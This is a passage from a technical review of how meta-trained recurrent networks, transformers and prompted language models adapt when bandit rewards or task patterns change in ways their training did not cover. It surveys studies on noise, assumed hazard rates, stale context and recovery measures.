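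The idea that noise shapes the weights has some theoretical support. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026), many sets of weights solve a task equally well without noise. With noise, the better ones keep the signal in the less noisy directions of the activity and have strong input connections. Above a certain noise level, the best solution under a limit on the size of the weights is to produce no output. Similarly, many networks can play a fixed bandit perfectly and differ only in what they would do after a reversal, and noise could make training more likely to produce the more responsive ones. But Vastola and Rajan analysed networks without squashing functions that learned to copy a target signal, so applying their results to bandit agents is a guess.

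### How far the result reaches

No other group appears to have repeated the test with untrained reversals. *A Domain-general Strategy for Hidden-state Inference in Humans and Noisy Neural Networks* (Lee and Wyart, 2024), from Wyart's own laboratory, is the closest follow-up. It trained networks on two tasks that both contained reversals, one with rewards and one with colours. Exact networks outperformed noisy ones, as one would expect if noise only makes up for missing experience. However, disturbances to the networks' activity after training harmed the noisy ones much less.

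Tuzsus and colleagues' best design included computation noise even though it was trained on drifting payoffs, which fits this pattern less well. But they programmed the noise to grow with the size of the update, whereas Findling and Wyart's networks had to develop this relationship through training. The networks and tasks also differed in other ways, so it is unclear which difference matters.

The evidence from people is also mixed. Findling and Wyart fitted a noisy delta rule to the choices of 198 people on a two-armed bandit with drifting rewards. People with the least noise earned less than people with a moderate amount, whereas simulated delta-rule learners only got worse as noise increased. The human pattern matches that of the networks, but nobody varied the noise experimentally, and people with little of it may have differed in other ways. Findling and Wyart also estimate that about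 30% of the noise fitted to human choices comes from consistent biases. Lee and Wyart found that people with noisier inference scored lower on a test of general reasoning. A little noise may help with drifting rewards even if it accompanies weaker reasoning elsewhere, but these results don't support a general claim that people with noisier inference adapt better.

The networks were small and were trained over a short horizon. Each reward counted half as much as one a trial earlier, so a reward five trials away had about 3% of the weight of an immediate one. Nobody knows whether a larger, gated network trained over a longer horizon would show the same benefit. The change was also simple. The two arms swapped rewards, so a miss on one was good evidence that the other was now better. The network had already learned both policies it needed and only had to switch between them. If a third arm had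 become the best, or both arms had become bad, getting the network to abandon its choice would have solved less of the problem.

It is also hard to choose a noise level that will prepare an agent for an unforeseen change. The useful level was about 0.5 for reversals and 1.0 for the symbol task, but Findling and Wyart found both values by testing networks on the conditions that training had left out. The level can't be chosen from training scores either, because exact and noisy networks both reach the optimum on fixed payoffs.

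## Changes that are faster, slower or differently patterned than in training

An agent that learns to track changing payoffs learns to track the changes in its training episodes. Later changes may come at another rate or follow another pattern. The outer loop scores the agent only on its training distribution, so a well-trained agent behaves as if that distribution still applied. Its errors then depend on what is different:

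| Departure from training | What the agent assumes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs change more or less often | The hazard rate, or range of rates, in training | Late switches if changes are more frequent, false switches if they are rarer |
| Payoffs drift instead of jumping, or change at random instead of on a schedule | The pattern in training | Small corrections after a large jump, or a switch at the wrong time |
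| The arms are related in another way | The old relation | Wrong conclusions about the arm it isn't choosing |
| The episode lasts longer | The timing of training episodes | Expecting changes on the wrong trials |
| Something varies that was constant in training | The constant value | Mistaking extra noise for a change in payoffs |

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classifies changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how directly the agent can observe it. Rewards can change, and so can the effects of actions. On a two-armed bandit, the agent sometimes can't distinguish between the two. If the two actions swap effects, the agent's experience is the same as after a reward reversal, so an agent trained on reversals can cope.

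### The cost of assuming the wrong hazard rate

For example, two agents use the two-step belief update to choose between the two arms, whose reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 occasionally swap. One agent assumes a hazard rate of 0.05 and the other 0.001. Both are confident that the left arm is good.

The agent that assumes 0.05 switches after two misses in a row, and almost never otherwise. If each trial brings a miss with probability q, the average wait for two in a row is

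(1 + q)/q² trials.

Just after a real swap, q is 0.8 and the wait is 2.8 trials. As long as the arms don't swap, q is 0.2 and the first false switch comes after 30 trials on average. The agent that assumes 0.001 needs five misses in a row, or a longer run in which misses clearly outnumber wins. The two agents compare as follows:

| Assumed hazard rate | Average trials before switching after a swap | Average trials before a false switch if nothing changes | Share of trials on the worse arm if nothing changes |
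|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 30 | 6% |
| 0.001 | 7.7 | about 2,000 | 0.1% |

Each trial on the worse arm reduces expected reward by 0.6. If the arms swap about once every 1,000 trials, the agent that assumes a swap probability of 0.05 per trial gains about 3 units of reward by noticing the swap sooner, but loses about 35 units to false switches. If the arms swap every 20 trials, the agent that assumes 0.001 loses about 3 extra units at each swap that happens when it is fully confident. There are about 50 swaps in 1,000 trials, although some happen before it has regained full confidence.

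A network trained on both calm and volatile episodes could infer the hazard rate instead of assuming one value, but only within the range it has learned. If its candidate rates are 0.001 and 0.05 and the true rate is 0.2, its estimate will normally approach 0.05, and more experience won't raise it above that.

In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel tested networks on sequences that changed at rates not used in training. Networks trained on more changeable sequences made larger updates, so the training rate affected how they learned. But the networks still predicted well at the new rates. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a wrong hazard rate makes an agent slow or jumpy but doesn't stop it from tracking the better arm. The networks only made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward an agent would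 lose.

### Schedules, jumps and drifts

An agent can know the average rate of change and still be wrong about the timing. Suppose that in training the arms swap exactly every 20 trials. The ideal agent switches on trial 21 without waiting for a miss, and treats all earlier misses as chance. If the arms instead swap after trial 10, outcomes favouring the left arm already outnumber the others by about six. This lead then shrinks by 0.6 per trial on average, so the agent stays with the worse arm for about ten trials. An agent that assumes a 0.05 probability of a swap on every trial takes about three trials to switch.

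Genewein and colleagues tested their trained sequence predictors on a changed pattern by giving them new sequences with random segment lengths. The networks trained on the LIN pattern made almost the same total error as the exact LIN method.

On a new pattern of changes, most networks trained on repeated midpoint splits did slightly better than partition tree weighting, the exact method for the training pattern. The networks that had matched partition tree weighting most closely in training tended to be the least robust to the new pattern.

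This is good evidence that the networks had learned to rely on the patterns in their training data. Networks trained directly on the random segments did better than LIN, so the segments were not too difficult for the networks to learn. A near-perfect score in training can therefore be a bad sign if the pattern is likely to change.

How an agent should respond to a large prediction error depends on whether payoffs jump or drift. If payoffs jump, a large error suggests that the old estimate is obsolete, and the learning rate should be close to 1. If payoffs drift by a roughly constant amount, a large error is mostly noise, and the agent should correct by the same fraction as after a small one. Suppose an agent expects drift and its learning rate has settled at 0.3. If the payoff then jumps by 40 points, the agent's estimate will still be about 7 points off after five more rewards.

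Foucault, Weber and Hunt found in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* that people can adjust to either jumps or gradual drift. On each trial, participants placed a paddle on a ring to catch a beam of light. The beams' average direction jumped in one experiment and drifted in the other, with 30 people in each. Participants in the jump experiment corrected a larger share of their error when the error was large, while those in the drift experiment kept a more even learning rate. A Bayesian model that expected jumps fit all 30 participants in the first experiment better than one that expected drift, but only three in the second.

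The researchers also simulated the drift model on the sequences with jumps. Participants could choose between a narrow and a wide paddle, and the wide one was better when beams were widely scattered. After a jump in direction, the drift model wrongly inferred that the beams had become more scattered, and for seven trials it chose the wide paddle more often than after a real increase in scatter. Participants widened the paddle only briefly after a jump. An agent that expects the wrong pattern of change may therefore also misjudge other things, such as how noisy its rewards are.

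Participants knew from the instructions how the direction would change, so they didn't have to discover the pattern. One reviewer objected that the study only compared summaries of behaviour with the models' predictions, instead of fitting the models to participants' responses. The study is still good evidence that a person can switch between ways of learning after being told about a task. A frozen recurrent agent could do something similar only if it had been trained with an input for that information. Foucault and Meyniel suggested giving networks a label for the current structure of a task, but the label would help only with structures included in the network's training.

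### When the arms are related in a new way

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five kinds of two-armed bandit and tested each agent on all five. None of the payoffs changed within an episode. In one kind, the two reward probabilities were independent. In the others they always added up to 1:

- easy, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1
- medium, with 0.75 and 0.25
- hard, with 0.6 and 0.4
- uniform, with one probability drawn from anywhere between 0 and 1

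An example shows why training on any of the linked bandits made agents worse on independent arms. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.9. An agent that expects linked arms takes each win on the left as evidence that the right arm is bad. If it starts on the left and leaves only when misses there outnumber wins, it has a one-in-three chance of never trying the right arm.

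The agent can't correct this mistake without trying the right arm, which its assumption makes it less likely to do. A predictor keeps receiving informative data even when its assumption is wrong. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a basic difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Its bounds on how well an agent generalises beyond its training distribution have to account for how the agent's choices affect its data.

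Among the linked bandits, training on easy cases transferred better than training on hard ones. Agents trained on easy or medium bandits did well on the uniform ones, and did about as well on the hard ones as agents trained on those, or slightly better. Agents trained on hard bandits did relatively poorly on the other linked kinds.

This asymmetry probably arises because the hard-trained agents never learned the best policy well. Choosing the better arm brings only 0.2 more reward per trial on hard bandits, compared with 0.8 on easy ones, so the training signal is much weaker. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be responsible. Wrong assumptions about the payoffs can't explain the asymmetry, because the best policy for all four kinds of linked bandit is to choose whichever arm more outcomes have favoured so far, however large the difference between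 the arms. An ideal agent trained on one kind would therefore play optimally on the other three.

The easy-to-hard result may not carry over to arms that swap during an episode. The best policy then does depend on the payoffs, because an unrewarded pull is stronger evidence of a swap when the good arm usually gives a reward.

Richer training tasks may also transfer better than simpler ones. Foucault and Meyniel trained some networks on sequences with two hidden probabilities, one for each previous symbol, and these networks still did well when a single probability governed the whole sequence. Networks trained on a single probability did much worse when the probability depended on the previous symbol. A single probability is the case where the two are equal, so a network that tracks both can handle it, but a network that has learned to track only one cannot represent two different values.

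### Longer episodes and unfamiliar noise

Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on the pattern of repeated splits and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols, 16 times as long as in training. The networks' total error grew relative to the exact method's as the sequences got longer. LSTMs, with or without an added memory stack, performed best. None of the recurrent networks broke down, which shows that their activity can remain stable far beyond the trained length.

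Part of the error came from predicting changes at the wrong time. In a 512-symbol sequence with the same pattern of changes, a change is most likely after step 256 instead of step 128, and the probability of one after step 128 falls from ½ to ¼. On a 512-symbol sequence without any changes, an LSTM made most of its extra errors around steps 128 and 384. It seemed to predict a change at step 128, as in training, and another at step 384, which would have been 128 steps into a second training sequence.

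The recurrent networks also underestimated the probability of a change after step 256, where all their training sequences had ended. As a result, they predicted better than the exact method when no change occurred after that step, and worse when one did.

Networks trained on sequences of 32 symbols did worse on both shorter and longer sequences than networks trained on the test length. Running a network for too long therefore doesn't explain all of the error. Sequence length also affects when changes are likely.

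A bandit agent might fail in long episodes for another reason. Wang and colleagues' networks receive the trial number as an input, and in a longer episode it takes values that never occurred in training. The value of exploration also depends on how many trials remain, so an agent trained on 100-trial episodes could reasonably stop exploring near trial 100. That would be a mistake if the episode had 1,000 trials.

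Reward noise, for example, may have been constant in training. The agent described earlier assumes reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a hazard rate of 0.05. If the real probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the good arm gives no reward on 40% of trials, and two misses in a row come after about 9 trials on average instead of 30. The agent treats this ordinary bad luck as a swap and leaves the good arm more than three times as often. It should respond less to each outcome, but it never had to estimate the noise in training.

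### Training on a wider range of changes

The most direct remedy is to include more kinds of change in training. For a predictor, the ideal solution puts a limit on what this costs. If a pattern makes up a share w of the training sequences, the mixture over all patterns has a total extra log loss of at most

log(1/w)

compared with the best predictor for that pattern alone. Suppose that payoffs drift in one training sequence out of 1,000. On a drifting sequence, the ideal predictor then loses less than 10 bits in total for not knowing the pattern in advance, however long the sequence is. If the pattern never appears in training, w is 0 and the formula gives no limit at all. Adding a little of many patterns therefore seems like a good bargain.

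The limit applies to the ideal mixture, though, which training may not find. A pattern that appears in one sequence out of 1,000 contributes little to the training loss, so a network could ignore it and still get a very good average score.

Genewein and colleagues describe two early attempts to train on very wide distributions. Kirsch and colleagues (2022) created up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) tasks by scrambling images of handwritten digits and reassigning their labels. They found that a general learning procedure required both a large enough network and a varied enough set of tasks. The Adaptive Agent Team (2023) trained agents on 25 billion distinct tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds. With their weights frozen, the agents adapted to new tasks within tens of seconds to a few hundred seconds of interaction.

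More recently, *METTA* (2026) gave its agent an adaptive neural memory, which it contrasts with the passive memory updates of ordinary recurrent agents. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method's lead in success rate reached about 40% on entirely new families of tasks, and it generalised to these families much better than RL² did. This suggests that the form of an agent's memory can limit how well it adapts, even with the same training tasks.

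Other researchers have applied the approach to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games including Minesweeper, blackjack and rock–paper–scissors, then tests it on others such as Mastermind and mazes. The games differ too much for a fixed strategy from one to help much in another, so the model has to work out each new game from its own attempts.

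But learning an unfamiliar task is different from noticing that a familiar one has changed. An agent could be excellent at new mazes and still return to a target's old location after the target moves. Run and Ding make this point about the whole field, and recommend measuring how well agents recover after a change while varying how often changes occur and how visible they are. The results on new Meta-World families don't include such a test, so they can't show whether the agent would recover from a change partway through a task.

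### Giving more weight to the hardest tasks

Ordinary training maximises the average score, so an agent can do badly on rare tasks without lowering its average much. If 95% of training episodes are calm and 5% are volatile, an agent that always assumes a low hazard rate would do well on average but poorly in every volatile episode. Robust training methods instead optimise the average over the worst-scoring tasks, for example the worst 5%, which would probably include most of the volatile episodes.

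Training an agent to do better on hard tasks usually involves a tradeoff, because the agent may do worse on common ones. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) found this tradeoff between ordinary training and RoML, a robust method, on simulated running robots. The paper's own method uses a model to choose which tasks to train on. On a robot whose mass varied between tasks, it scored over 9% better than ordinary training on the worst 5% of tasks, and about 10% better than RoML on average. The agents used PEARL, which estimates a hidden description of the task instead of carrying a recurrent state through it, so recurrent agents might respond differently.

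There is some evidence that robust training also helps outside the training distribution. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) reports that minimising the loss on high-risk tasks improved stability and generalisation in networks trained to predict how physical systems respond to input signals. All the training signals were white noise, and the tests included two other kinds of signal.

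However, such methods mostly change how much each training task counts, and do not add new kinds of task. If all payoff changes in training are jumps, the worst 5% of episodes will still contain no drifts. *Fast and Robust* (2025) describes its goal as robust adaptation under a fixed distribution of tasks. It also notes that optimising for the single worst task can be unstable without special techniques.

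### Tracking the pattern of change separately

Instead of trying to anticipate every pattern, Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, let the agent learn the pattern while it is in use. Their method, TRIO, works as follows:

1. During training, a recurrent network learns to estimate a hidden property of each task, such as the friction of a minigolf course, from the agent's experience.
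2. A policy learns to act on this estimate and its uncertainty. Training covers many different starting beliefs about the property, but doesn't include the sequence of changes that the agent will face later.
3. During testing, after each task, a curve-fitting method called a Gaussian process uses the estimates so far to predict the property's next value. This prediction becomes the agent's starting belief for the next task.

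The weights of TRIO's two trained networks stay frozen during testing, and only the fitted curve changes. In one minigolf test, friction rose and fell in a smooth wave, and TRIO performed as well as a version that was given the correct distribution of friction before each task. In another test, friction rose gradually until a repair suddenly lowered it. TRIO predicted that friction would keep rising, so after each repair it hit the ball too hard and sent it past the hole, for a penalty of 100 points. It recovered within a few episodes.

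RL² did worse because it started every task without information about the friction. It took gentle first shots to test it, which worked on a fast surface but wasted strokes on a slow one. TRIO also did better than RL² when a simulated robot had to match a changing target speed or reach a changing goal.

The comparison shows that carrying information from one task to the next helps, but not that a recurrent agent needs a separate module to do this. RL² might have done much better if it had trained on sequences of changing tasks and kept its hidden state between them. TRIO's curve fitting relies on the next value continuing a recent trend, which is why the sudden repairs caused errors.

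TRIO would also be hard to apply directly to a restless bandit. During training, it needs the true value of each task's hidden property. Each task stays fixed for a whole episode, so the agent knows when that value may change. On a restless bandit, the agent would have to work out when one stable period ended and the next began.

### Training the weights again after deployment

The remaining option is to let the weights change again, so that the agent can learn a pattern missing from its original training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) describes one such method, LILAC. It estimates a hidden description of each episode's task, and an LSTM learns to predict the next description from earlier ones. The agent keeps training its policy and its model of the changes on stored experience. In simulated environments with persistent change,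 LILAC did much better than methods that ignored the changes.

The agent can act on a predicted change before it sees any rewards from the new task. Xie and colleagues therefore expect it to cope even when tasks change quickly, if the changes resemble earlier ones. When the changes take a new form, the agent must first collect enough experience to learn it. Poiani and colleagues also object that LILAC's model of change makes the next task depend only on the current one. For example, a surface with medium friction might be getting rougher or smoother, and its current friction alone doesn't show which.

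Retraining a recurrent agent would bring back the slow outer loop of weight updates that the frozen agent did without. Wang and colleagues trained their first bandit agents for 20,000 episodes. Retraining a similar agent would therefore help only if the new pattern lasted a long time, because an occasional one would end before the weights had adjusted to it. The experimenter would also have to repeat any earlier tests, which applied only to the old weights, to check that the agent could still handle the changes it had originally learned to track.

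## Transformers that adapt from their context when rewards change

A recurrent network has to compress what it has learned about the current arms into its hidden state. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, instead receives the sequence of past actions and rewards on every trial, up to some maximum length. This sequence is called its context. Each trial adds to the context and so can change the next choice, even if the weights stay frozen. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes that meta-reinforcement learning increasingly uses transformers, with this input sequence as their memory instead of an explicit hidden state.

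### How attention weighs old rewards

A transformer combines past trials through attention. For each past trial j it computes a key kⱼ and a vector vⱼ that holds the trial's content. For the current trial it computes a query q. The output is a weighted average of the contents,

Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ).

The score q·kⱼ determines how much trial j counts. (Real transformers also rescale the scores, and they repeat the operation in parallel and over several layers.)

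If all the scores are equal, the output is a plain average, which responds very slowly to a reversal. A transformer can reproduce the effect of a fading memory by giving older trials lower scores. If the score falls by 0.105 with each trial of age, each trial's weight is 0.9 times that of the trial after it, and the output is close to the delta rule's estimate with α = 0.1.

However, the old outcomes remain in the transformer's context. An outcome from 500 trials ago is as readable as the latest one, and only a low attention weight stops it from affecting the choice. In the one-unit recurrent agent, by contrast, each new outcome permanently shrinks the old ones' share of the unit's activity.

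A fixed discount on old outcomes can leave them with too much weight as the context grows. Suppose the arms' rewards swapped ten trials ago, after 100 trials without a change, and the network gives each outcome from before the swap an attention score 4.5 lower than each later one. An old outcome then counts about 1% as much as a new one, and the old outcomes together have 10% of the weight. With 1,000 trials before the swap, the same discount leaves them with 53%. A discount that keeps growing with age avoids this problem, but the network has to learn it during training.

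The advantage appears when an old situation returns. Suppose a website's visitors want different content on weekdays and at weekends. On Saturday morning, a few clicks could be enough for a transformer to find the similar records from last Saturday and attend to them. A recurrent network could also keep separate weekday and weekend estimates, but it has to store the weekend estimates all week, before there is any sign that they will be useful again. The transformer can select the relevant records when they are needed, as long as they still fit in its context.

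### Stale context and how to measure it

Run and Ding study sequential decision-making in which the agent's parameters are fixed, so it adapts through its context, and the environment changes while that context accumulates. They call a piece of context valid if the agent makes better decisions with it than without it, so an outcome's age does not determine whether it is valid.

Several of the failures Run and Ding list could produce similar average scores. In stale imitation, the agent copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. In context inertia, a long history outweighs the new evidence, as in the example with 1,000 trials. Run and Ding suggest testing for inertia by varying the amount of history before a change while keeping the evidence after it the same. An agent can also forget too much, which makes it slow to recover when an old situation returns.

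One of their proposed measures is recovery time. For a change on trial τ, it is the smallest k for which

average reward of the agent ≥ c × average reward of the best policy,

with both averages taken over a window of w trials starting at τ + k. With reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 0.9, the agent has recovered once it chooses the better arm on about 87% of trials. The choice of c needs some care. In Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's bandit with an arm that jumps before every trial, the best possible agent earns only 89% of the oracle's reward, so with c = 0.9 it would on average never count as recovered.

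Another measure, stale-context sensitivity, is the reward an agent earns with only valid context minus the reward it earns when the experimenter adds outdated context. The closest test for a recurrent agent would be to reset its hidden state when the rewards change and measure how much more reward it earns.

### Three ways to train such an agent

The most direct method is reinforcement learning over long contexts, which is RL² with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. Rewards don't always change within a context. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, for example, the agent keeps the transcript of all its attempts at a game, but the game's rewards and rules stay the same across attempts.

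Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a transformer on records of another algorithm's learning. Each record runs from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it, so it has to reproduce the improvement as well as the final skill. In the usual version, each record comes from one task with fixed rewards. Run and Ding warn that a model trained on such records may keep relying on old behaviour that earned high rewards, whereas one trained on records that include reward changes could learn to adapt.

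A decision-pretrained transformer receives a set of past interactions with a task and learns to predict the best action, which an oracle supplies during training. On fixed bandits, this kind of training ideally produces Thompson sampling. Rewards usually stay fixed in this work too. In *In-Context Curiosity* (2025), for example, each test bandit has three arms whose average payoffs are drawn once and then stay the same. An ideal network trained only on such bandits would adapt as slowly after a swap as the ideal recurrent agent trained without swaps.

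Run and Ding propose asking whether the training data contain contexts in which useful evidence becomes invalid, and whether training then rewards the model for changing its behaviour. Training on many tasks doesn't guarantee this if each context contains only one task, just as changes between episodes don't teach a recurrent agent to track changes within an episode.

### A transformer trained on rewards that rise and fall

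Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, did train a transformer on changing rewards. They used supervised learning, with another algorithm providing the target actions. In each round the agent chose among ten actions, each described by 32 numbers. The reward was

(a·w + noise) × cos(2πbt),

where a is the chosen action's description, w is a hidden set of weights and t is the round.

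When the cosine is negative, the ranking of the ten actions is reversed, so the best action becomes the worst. The change is gradual, and the ranking flips every 1/(2b) rounds. In the training data, it flipped every 100, 50, 33 or 25 rounds, with 100,000 samples for each interval. Chen and colleagues then tested the network, a 16-layer GPT-2, for 200 rounds on two new speeds, with flips every 28 and every 20 rounds.

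Chen and colleagues compared the transformer with Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a version of UCB for actions described by numbers. They also combined each of these with MASTER, a method that restarts a learner when its tests indicate that the environment has changed. The transformer had lower regret than the other methods when flips came every 28 rounds, within the range of the training data, but not when they came every 20 rounds, faster than any in training. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of this advantage to the limited range of the training data.

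The transformer had trained on rewards that followed a cosine, and the other methods were not given this pattern, so the first result doesn't show that the transformer handles changes better in general. An outcome from an upside-down period is still informative about w if the network reverses its sign, so a network that had learned the pattern could use evidence that a restart would discard.

MASTER may also have been a weak baseline over such a short run. As the paper defines it, one of its tests triggers a restart only if predicted rewards exceed actual rewards by a large enough margin on average. For a horizon of 200 rounds, the required margin is at least about 58, although the theory assumes rewards no larger than 1. Unless the experiment used smaller thresholds, this test could hardly have triggered. MASTER would then have depended on its other mechanism, running short-lived copies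 of the learner that use data only from recent rounds.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test with 1,000 rounds, in which rewards rose from between 0 and 1 to between 3 and 4 during two periods of about 50 rounds. The transformer, trained only on rewards between 0 and 1, did well here too. But if the rewards of all ten actions rose together, as the description suggests, the best action stayed the same, so the agent had nothing to relearn.

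The paper also proves that a transformer can approximate both restarts and the use of short recent windows. Over T rounds with J − 1 changes, its regret grows no faster than about √(JT), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of training samples is proportional to T³ log T. For 200 rounds, that is about 42 million times an unknown constant, whereas the experiment used 400,000 samples. The theorem shows that this kind of tracking is possible, but it can't explain how well the trained network did.

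### A language model trained on changing maps

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small set of weights added to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model played Frozen Lake, a game on a grid with holes and a goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and every other move gave 0. The model couldn't see the map, so it had to learn the route from earlier episodes in its context.

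The training data came from 250 maps. Within a context, the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes, so the model was trained to stop relying on an old map. In the test, the map changed without warning after 30 episodes. The new map could differ in its holes, start, goal and grid size. The average reward over 50 trials fell when the map changed, then rose almost to its earlier level.

This is good evidence that a frozen transformer can recover from a change after training on similar ones. Rentschler and Roberts also conclude that the model prioritized recent interactions, but the evidence for that is thinner. They reported no baseline for the test. A copy trained on contexts without map changes would have shown whether including those changes in training mattered, and a run with the old episodes deleted at the change would have shown how much the stale context hurt performance. A new starting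 square could also have revealed the change before the first reward.

The model also had trouble exploring. It often repeated the same path without reaching the goal, so in each evaluation the program made some of its moves at random during the first 20 episodes. The only detail given about the test is that the agent could "experiment" on the new map, so it is unclear whether the random moves resumed after the change. If they did, part of the recovery came from the program. Run and Ding call the work a useful proof of concept and ask for tests with several kinds of memory and with deliberately outdated context.

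### Language models that were only prompted

Most tests of language models don't train them on changing rewards. The experimenter describes the task in words and adds each outcome to the context. The model's training text may describe many changing situations, but nobody knows what hazard rate or pattern of change the model learned from it.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested four models as agents that complete scheduling tasks with software tools. Three groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group was reliable at any time, and the agent learned which one from successes and failures. Group A was reliable for 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After that, B stayed reliable, A became reliable again, or C became reliable for the first time. The table shows the share of the agents' calls that went to the reliable group over the following 25 turns,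 averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | B stays reliable | A is reliable again | C is reliable for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% |

All four models used the reliable group more when it had also worked before. For MiMo, at least, this more likely came from an old habit than from reusing the earlier evidence. MiMo made only 40% of its calls to B even when B had been reliable for a long time and stayed so, and it seems never to have stopped using A, which was the right choice again once A became reliable.

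GPT-5.5 did better than its low shares suggest, because it often called several groups in the same turn. A turn counted as successful if at least one call went to the reliable group, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 87% of turns even when C was new. This is like pulling all the arms of a bandit at once, which gives information about each. An agent has little reason to commit to one group when there is no penalty for extra calls.

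Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score was the product of the reliable group's shares in the periods after each boundary, so it was high only if the agent did well in every period. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for the other two models. The stronger models could therefore follow the changes but didn't do so by default. The instruction gave them the rule, though, so this doesn't show that they could have worked it out from the rewards.

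Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested models on a restless bandit with two arms. Most were small models that return a choice without writing out any reasoning. The seven open models chose the better arm on 49% to 69% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.8% for the benchmark's reference score. Jev, a commercial model, scored 63.9%. Jev tracked the reversals, but slowly. It chose the new best arm 36.7% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal, and 85.0% of the time in trials 15 to 19.

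Tests that changed the rule in a card-sorting task gave conflicting results. The models in Hou's test got 25% to 32% correct, which is close to chance. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that larger general-purpose models typically responded more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback. The models differ in too many ways to say whether size, written reasoning or the wording of the task explains the conflict.

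A single error can be enough for a full reversal. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which several stimuli each had a correct response, and an unannounced switch changed the correct responses. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after the switch. In some sessions, both people and language models then changed their responses to all the stimuli after one error, while in others they relearned gradually. One error is strong evidence of a switch only if errors are otherwise rare, so the result may not extend to a bandit task in which the good arm goes unrewarded on one trial in five.

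### Too stubborn or too quick to forget?

Earlier tests of prompted models appear to contradict each other. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 a choice between two arms with equal, fixed payoffs. With the most predictable output settings, Gemini-2.5 chose the first arm on an average of 61% of trials, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 49 points, so most runs must have chosen the same arm almost every time. For people, the standard deviation was 18 points. When one arm was clearly better, the models rarely tried the other again.

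*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), by contrast, found a strong recency bias, with models tending to choose whichever option had just given the highest reward. The difference may come from the feedback the models received. In the recency study, participants saw the rewards from both options, including the one they hadn't chosen. In an ordinary bandit, a model sees an arm's reward only if it chooses that arm. Language models may therefore react quickly to new evidence but still miss a change because they don't check the other arms. Hou's results fit this explanation. In a task that measures exploration, all eight models responded less than people did to having more future choices in which to use what they learned.

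Models trained to imitate people belong in a separate group. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in many psychology experiments, including a task with several reversals. Centaur responded weakly to a single reversal at trial 50, and in some runs not at all. Minitaur, a smaller model trained on similar data, never switched arms in Hou's restless bandit.

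Good predictions of human choices don't rule out this failure. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials of a task with one reversal, because people repeat themselves most of the time. If the same model makes its own choices, it will repeat its first one on every trial.

### Which findings on recurrent agents carry over

The clearest parallel with recurrent agents is the dependence on the training distribution, since Chen and colleagues' transformer lost its advantage when changes came faster than in training. This parallel is to be expected, because the argument that training favours the ideal solution does not depend on the network being recurrent, and Genewein and colleagues' near-ideal predictors included transformers.

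None of these studies tested whether a transformer learns faster in volatile contexts than in calm ones, as Wang and colleagues did for a recurrent agent. As with a recurrent agent, an experimenter could count how many misses occur before the transformer switches, after a calm history and after a volatile one. Deleting the earlier trials from the context would show whether any difference depends on them. This is harder to do in a recurrent network because its hidden state mixes old and new evidence.

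The finding that computation noise helps agents cope with untrained reversals is also untested in transformers, and there is reason to doubt that it would carry over. Noise in Findling and Wyart's networks could build up from trial to trial, whereas the actions and rewards in a transformer's context stay exact even if the computation on each trial is noisy.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Rentschler and Roberts trained a recurrent network on the same changing tasks for comparison, so it is still unclear whether an agent gains more from keeping the full record when old situations return than it loses when they don't.
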